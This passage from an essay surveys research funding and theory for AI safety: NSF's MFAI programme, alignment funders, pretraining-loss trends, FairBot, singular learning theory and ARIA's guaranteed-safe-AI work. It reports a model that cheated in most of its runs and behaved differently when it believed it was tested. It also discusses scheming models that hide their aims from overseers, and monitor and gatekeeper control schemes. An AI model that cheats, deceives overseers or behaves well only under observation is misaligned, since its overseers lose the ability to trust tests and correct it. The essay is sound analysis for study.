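|P(misbehaviour | the model believes it is being tested) − P(misbehaviour | it believes the situation is real)| ≤ ε

for some small ε. In peralice's experiment, the corresponding difference was 27 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and 4 for Fable 5.1. But the experiment varied what the models were told, which is not the same as what they believed. And Fable 5.1 comes much closer to meeting the requirement although it cheated in more than half of its runs. The definition describes models whose tests can be trusted, which is worth having, but good behaviour needs a definition of its own.

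The hard word to define in the formula is "believes". Levine wants definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure them in an AI system, or to establish that it has none. Goals and beliefs both matter for safety. The same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and a drone with a harmless goal is still dangerous if its map wrongly shows a motorway as the delivery address.

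Some definitions of this kind have led to theorems. Levine's example is a game in which two programs each choose whether to cooperate after reading the other's code. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" is true if it is provable. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this, and by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any system that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true" also proves the statement. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that refuses, as long as arithmetic proves only truths about the programs.

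Nothing could be proved until somebody defined the game and the program, and few people would have guessed the result. It is still far from applying to a language model, whose code is mostly a list of weights that are hard to prove anything about. Simon and colleagues admit a related difficulty. They compare their theory to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Each level can support the next, but theirs is the farthest from psychology, and functions with human meaning are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs by the brightness of pixels, which is why people train networks to do it, and deception is probably even harder to define. The reply therefore refutes the claim that mathematicians have nothing to do, but it doesn't show that they will finish in time to help.

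### Theory is too slow

An MFAI grant lasts 36 months. OpenAI has published measurements for 13 models from roughly the past four years, a rate of about ten every 36 months. A theorist who starts by studying the newest model may publish when few people still use it.

NSF responded in 2024 that practice would soon slow down without better foundations. OpenAI's measurements of pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, allow a test of this forecast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, pretraining loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability p to "chocolate". The penalty is −ln p, which is 0 for certainty and 0.69 for a probability of one half. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average penalty over many tokens.

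*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a new model gives to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. If missing theory were holding the field back, one would expect progress to slow rather than speed up.

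The forecast looked better for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pretraining at OpenAI had nearly stopped improving when NSF wrote its call for proposals. The models kept improving because developers found another method, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

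The size of the recent jump is somewhat uncertain. The sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern, which he doubts, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability do not show the same break in trend. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the standstill was mostly an engineering problem that engineers solved.

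The forecast has still failed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time, and METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find fast progress in the skills needed for AI research. A limit could still appear, but two and a half years is a long time in this field. This failure weakens the case that progress depends on theory, but not the case that reliability does. The need for theory to make AI reliable is perhaps more urgent now, since Kinniment and colleagues also find that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

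The same progress may speed up theory. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, often in a form that a computer can check line by line. Levine mentions an example related to safety, in which researchers translated the theory of FairBot and similar programs into the language of the proof checker Lean, and an automated system writes the proofs that particular pairs of programs cooperate. If proofs become easy to produce, the main limit on theory will be finding the right definitions and good statements to prove.

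Simon and colleagues consider the objection that people need not build the theory themselves because AI will understand itself before we do. They answer that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs will more likely come from human scientists working with AI than from AI alone. Mathematical results since they wrote this in April 2026 have made the second claim less certain. It may hold up better for deep learning than for pure mathematics, because a theory of training must agree with experiments as well as be consistent. Their remaining argument, about safety, is that some humans must oversee AI systems unless people are willing to let the systems police themselves, and that a theory humans can follow would help them do so.

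A proof that nobody understands could be enough for a guarantee, though not necessarily for other purposes. A hospital that relies on a certified image classifier doesn't need to follow the proof if a trustworthy program has checked it. But people have to understand the statement being proved, including every definition and assumption, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, such as the weaker inequality in Levine's example. If an AI system wrote both the specification and the proof, its overseers would have very little to check.

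An unreadable proof is much less useful when a system fails in a way the proof's assumptions don't cover. Investigators want to know why the system failed and what else might fail for the same reason, and they may not be able to learn either from a million lines of verified logic. An engineer who understands why a bridge stands can make a fair guess about a load that the original calculation left out.

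## What funders focused on alignment pay for

Several funders with a narrower aim than NSF's have divided their money between theory and experiments. They want to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). AISI runs a fund with money from governments, companies and charities, which awarded over £27 million in its first round, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into the programme described in its *Safeguarded AI*. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals in 2026 for grants that could exceed $5 million.

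| Call | Money | Length of grants | Who may apply | Failure it starts from | Place of theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, MFAI | Up to $8.5m a year; $0.5m to $1.5m each | 3 years | US universities and non-profits | Nobody can explain why AI systems work or when they fail | The whole programme |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | About $40m; usually $50,000 to $5m each | Usually 0.5 to 2 years for a single project | Researchers, university labs and non-profits, including new ones | An AI system pursues goals that nobody gave it | A cluster of 2 topics out of 21 |
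| AISI, Alignment Project | Over £27m; £50,000 to £1m each | Not specified | Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams worldwide | Methods that work on today's models fail on more capable ones | Several theoretical fields, alongside experiments |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m in total | Work in 8-week cycles; programme ends in 2027 | Companies, universities and non-profits | AI writes software faster than people can verify it | A basis for tools that produce and check proofs |
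| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Up to $1m, or $1m to over $5m each | 1 to 3 years | Universities, laboratories, institutes and non-profits worldwide | Models learn goals that fail in new conditions | Some questions, mainly about what networks learn |

The sums overlap because Schmidt Sciences and ARIA also pay into the Alignment Project. MFAI is not small for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the outlet's main funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

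The funders also judge proposals differently. Schmidt Sciences wants a plausible argument that success would reduce the risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), while NSF asks MFAI applicants to make their mathematical innovations clear. A good theorem about two-layer networks might be enough for NSF, but Schmidt Sciences would want to know what it implies for a frontier model.

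### The reasons they give

Open Philanthropy pays mainly for experiments, reasoning that researchers can produce misaligned behaviour in the laboratory now and learn to catch it before it causes a disaster. It also acknowledges that its 21 topics lean towards areas its grant evaluators know, so the small share for theory partly reflects their expertise as well as any judgement of theory's value.

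Open Philanthropy's argument for theory concerns systems far more capable than people. Such a system might deceive its overseers or reliably tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave, in which case experience with weaker systems would be a poor guide. Open Philanthropy thinks people would need a more principled theory to know how far to trust it. In a footnote to *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy concedes that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques, but says there may still be enough time. Its argument is close to NSF's view that experiments are not enough, though NSF applies that view to existing systems.

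Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares the development of frontier models to alchemy. The funder complains that current methods often improve only a model's surface behaviour, which then breaks down in unfamiliar situations. It asks which theoretical predictions about what networks learn hold in practice, and where they fail. It also wants more experiments on overseeing systems that outperform their supervisors, because most of the work so far has been theoretical and models have only recently become capable enough to test the proposals.

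AISI says it funds many disciplines because no single one is likely to solve alignment. At the fund's launch, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" compared with AI development, Transformer reported. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. AISI's *Our priority research areas* is ordered roughly from the most theoretical questions to the most empirical. AISI had promised another round for summer 2026, but now says a similar programme this year is unlikely.

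None of these funders explains the length of its grants. Open Philanthropy prefers projects of two years or less, probably because it expects AI to change quickly. Schmidt Sciences allows three years, the same length as an MFAI grant, so funders concerned with alignment do not always require shorter projects.

### The programme NSF shared with Open Philanthropy

NSF and funders focused on alignment have worked together directly once, on NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023). NSF, Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures invited research on the safety of systems with machine-learned parts, such as self-driving cars and medical software. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, on grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy recommended a contribution of $5 million and described the aim as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems.

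Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for the system as a whole and why it mattered. They had to list the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe. They also had to propose a technique for establishing how safe it was, and test that technique by simulation, prototyping and use in actual systems. Any grant above $800,000 required an experiment on an actual system. NSF accepted empirical evidence as well as proofs because it thought verifying a learned component for every possible input might be impossible.

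NSF would not consider projects that improved safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy, so a proposal to explain double descent would probably have failed. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which seems to rule out much of the work on robustness certificates for image classifiers.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. A Princeton team proposed a supervisor that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to search for rare but realistic traffic situations in which driving software fails, and then improve the software to handle them. Only two projects were about generative systems. One, at Harvard, sought theoretical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour.

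The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that most of the researchers came from control theory, formal methods (the use of proofs to check software and hardware) and the study of systems that combine computers with machinery. One goal of the workshop was to bring in other perspectives. These fields probably dominated because they already had usable definitions of safety. It is much easier to state that a car must not hit a pedestrian than to define deception by a chatbot. NSF required a clear statement of safety, which may have steered funding towards problems for which people could already write one.

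NSF selected projects for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 and 2024 and has since archived the programme's page. It had planned only two rounds, so the programme's end is not evidence that NSF thought it had failed. There is also little reason to see MFAI as its replacement. NSF published the MFAI call in May 2024, less than four months after the earlier programme's second deadline, but does not list that programme among MFAI's predecessors. MFAI also does not require researchers to state a safety property or test it on a real system.

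### Which solution training finds

Open Philanthropy supports theoretical work that starts from particular dangers. A favourite topic is how to estimate the probability of misbehaviour too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when two internal signals are active together, and each is active on one input in 1,000. If the signals are independent, the risk is one in a million, and a researcher could estimate it from tens of thousands of inputs instead of millions. If they tend to occur together, the risk could be up to 1,000 times higher. The hard part is finding the relevant signals in a real model and learning how they depend on each other.

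Its other theoretical topic is inductive bias, the tendency of training to produce some of the solutions that fit the data more often than others. Open Philanthropy wants to know, among other things, how likely training is to produce a scheming model, one that hides its real aims. Singular learning theory, which Levine presents to mathematicians as a route into AI safety, is an attempt to understand inductive bias.

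If a network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and the right output is always 0, its squared error for an input of 1 is a²b². This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect solutions form two crossing lines. An ordinary bowl-shaped loss, such as a² + b², has only one perfect solution, where both weights are 0.

Now measure how many settings of the weights are nearly perfect, with a loss of at most ε. In the bowl, they fill a disc of area πε. For a²b², with both weights between −1 and 1, they fill a region around the two lines with area

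4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)),

which shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) as ε becomes small. For ε = 0.0001, the areas are about 0.0003 for the bowl and 0.22 for the crossing lines, which is about 700 times as large. For ε = 0.000001, the ratio is about 10,000. Solutions are called degenerate when the weights can move in some direction without changing what the network computes, and a search that picked weights at random would find the neighbourhood of such solutions far more often.

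The exponent of ε in the area is the learning coefficient, λ, which is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the crossing lines. In older statistics, the penalty for a model's complexity depends on half its number of weights. Sumio Watanabe proved that λ replaces this quantity in a wide class of models, provided the model can represent the true source of the data exactly.

His theorem is about Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights and gives more to those that predict the data better. After n examples, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. With 1,000 examples, that is 0.001 for the bowl and 0.0005 for the crossing lines. If a model contains both kinds of perfect solution, the ratio of the degenerate kind's probability to the other's grows slightly faster than √n.

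This could help with cases like the agent that learned to move right instead of going to the coin, where both rules fitted the training data. If researchers could calculate λ for the solutions that implement each rule, they would know which rule a Bayesian learner would eventually favour. The theory does not guarantee that this would be the intended rule, but knowing in advance that the learner would favour the shortcut would still be useful, because developers could change the training data before building the agent.

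But developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path downhill and could end at a solution that is neither the most degenerate nor the most common. Nobody has proved that gradient descent tends toward the same solutions as Bayesian learning. Levine suggests starting with the exactly solvable networks whose layers only multiply. Their loss falls in steps separated by long flat stretches, and one could ask whether a quantity like λ rises at each step. Mathematicians would first have to define that quantity on the flat stretches, because the usual definition works only at the bottom of a valley.

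Researchers can estimate λ around the solution a network has reached by continuing its training with added noise. In fairly small networks, the estimate jumps as new internal structure forms. This makes λ a promising measure of what happens in training, but doesn't show that λ determines which solution training reaches.

One project in the Alignment Project would change the training method instead. According to AISI, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a method whose behaviour is designed to follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, researchers might be able to calculate which solutions the method is likely to find without first proving anything about ordinary gradient descent.

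NSF could support much of this too. Its call for MFAI proposals lists algebraic geometry, which singular learning theory draws on, among the areas it welcomes. An MFAI project could reasonably end with a theorem about which solutions training tends to find. An alignment funder would then want to know whether those solutions are dangerous.

### Guaranteed safe AI

ARIA built its programme on a more ambitious idea, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that the probability of a blackout must stay below a certain limit. A verifier then supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

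A simplified power grid shows how such a proof can work. Let x be the difference between the grid's frequency and its target, and suppose an AI controller halves x every second. Then x² falls to a quarter of its value every second, so the frequency must approach the target. A function like x², which keeps falling until the system is where it should be, is called a Lyapunov function. For a real grid, such a function can be very hard to find but much easier to check, so AI can search for one and a small, trusted program can check it.

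In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to symbols and that the physical world is hard to model this way. He argued that living things and societies are too complicated to describe accurately enough, and that nobody can measure their present state in enough detail. On this view, a proof would cover only a rough approximation of what the AI system does. The real grid in the example also has disturbances. If a disturbance d is added each second, a difference of x becomes x/2 + d, and the proof that the difference approaches zero no longer applies.

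Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be useful without being complete, as long as it covers what matters for a particular use and rests on cautious assumptions about what people don't know. For the grid, engineers could assume only that no disturbance is larger than D. Once x is within 2D of the target, it stays there, because half of 2D plus a disturbance of at most D is at most 2D. This guarantee is weaker than the first one but holds for every pattern of disturbances within the limit.

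Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's current thesis, adds a safeguard in case the assumption fails. A monitor checks the world model against what happens while the system runs, and a backup controller can take over. The thesis also allows for uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

The reply is convincing for grids, where engineers have long experience of disturbances and can measure them. It is much weaker for an AI system that gives medical advice or negotiates with people. Nobody knows the equivalent of D for the ways a conversation can change someone's mind, and a limit cautious enough to be safe might prohibit every useful action. Dickson's objection therefore does not rule out guarantees in engineering, but it is a serious problem for extending them to general-purpose AI.

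ARIA has since moved towards the cases where guarantees are easiest. It originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. The plan included £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explained that the agency had cancelled that part because frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

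ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. It said that high-risk AI had become openly available, contrary to one of the programme's hypotheses. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither cites Dickson's objection as a reason, but it matters less after the change, because software's behaviour is much easier to model than a person's or a hospital's.

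An earlier project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, set a good precedent. Its software components with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even in a helicopter with people on board. Such proofs used to take enormous effort, which AI may now reduce. ARIA funds teams to build security-critical software with computer-checked proofs, and a separate team tests each system by attacking it.

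A proof that a firewall blocks forbidden traffic is valid even if a deceptive AI system wrote both the firewall and the proof, as long as the checker is sound and people have understood the specification. This is an advantage over methods that depend on trusting the AI. But the guarantee covers only the firewall, and the AI may still behave badly elsewhere. Ammann lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
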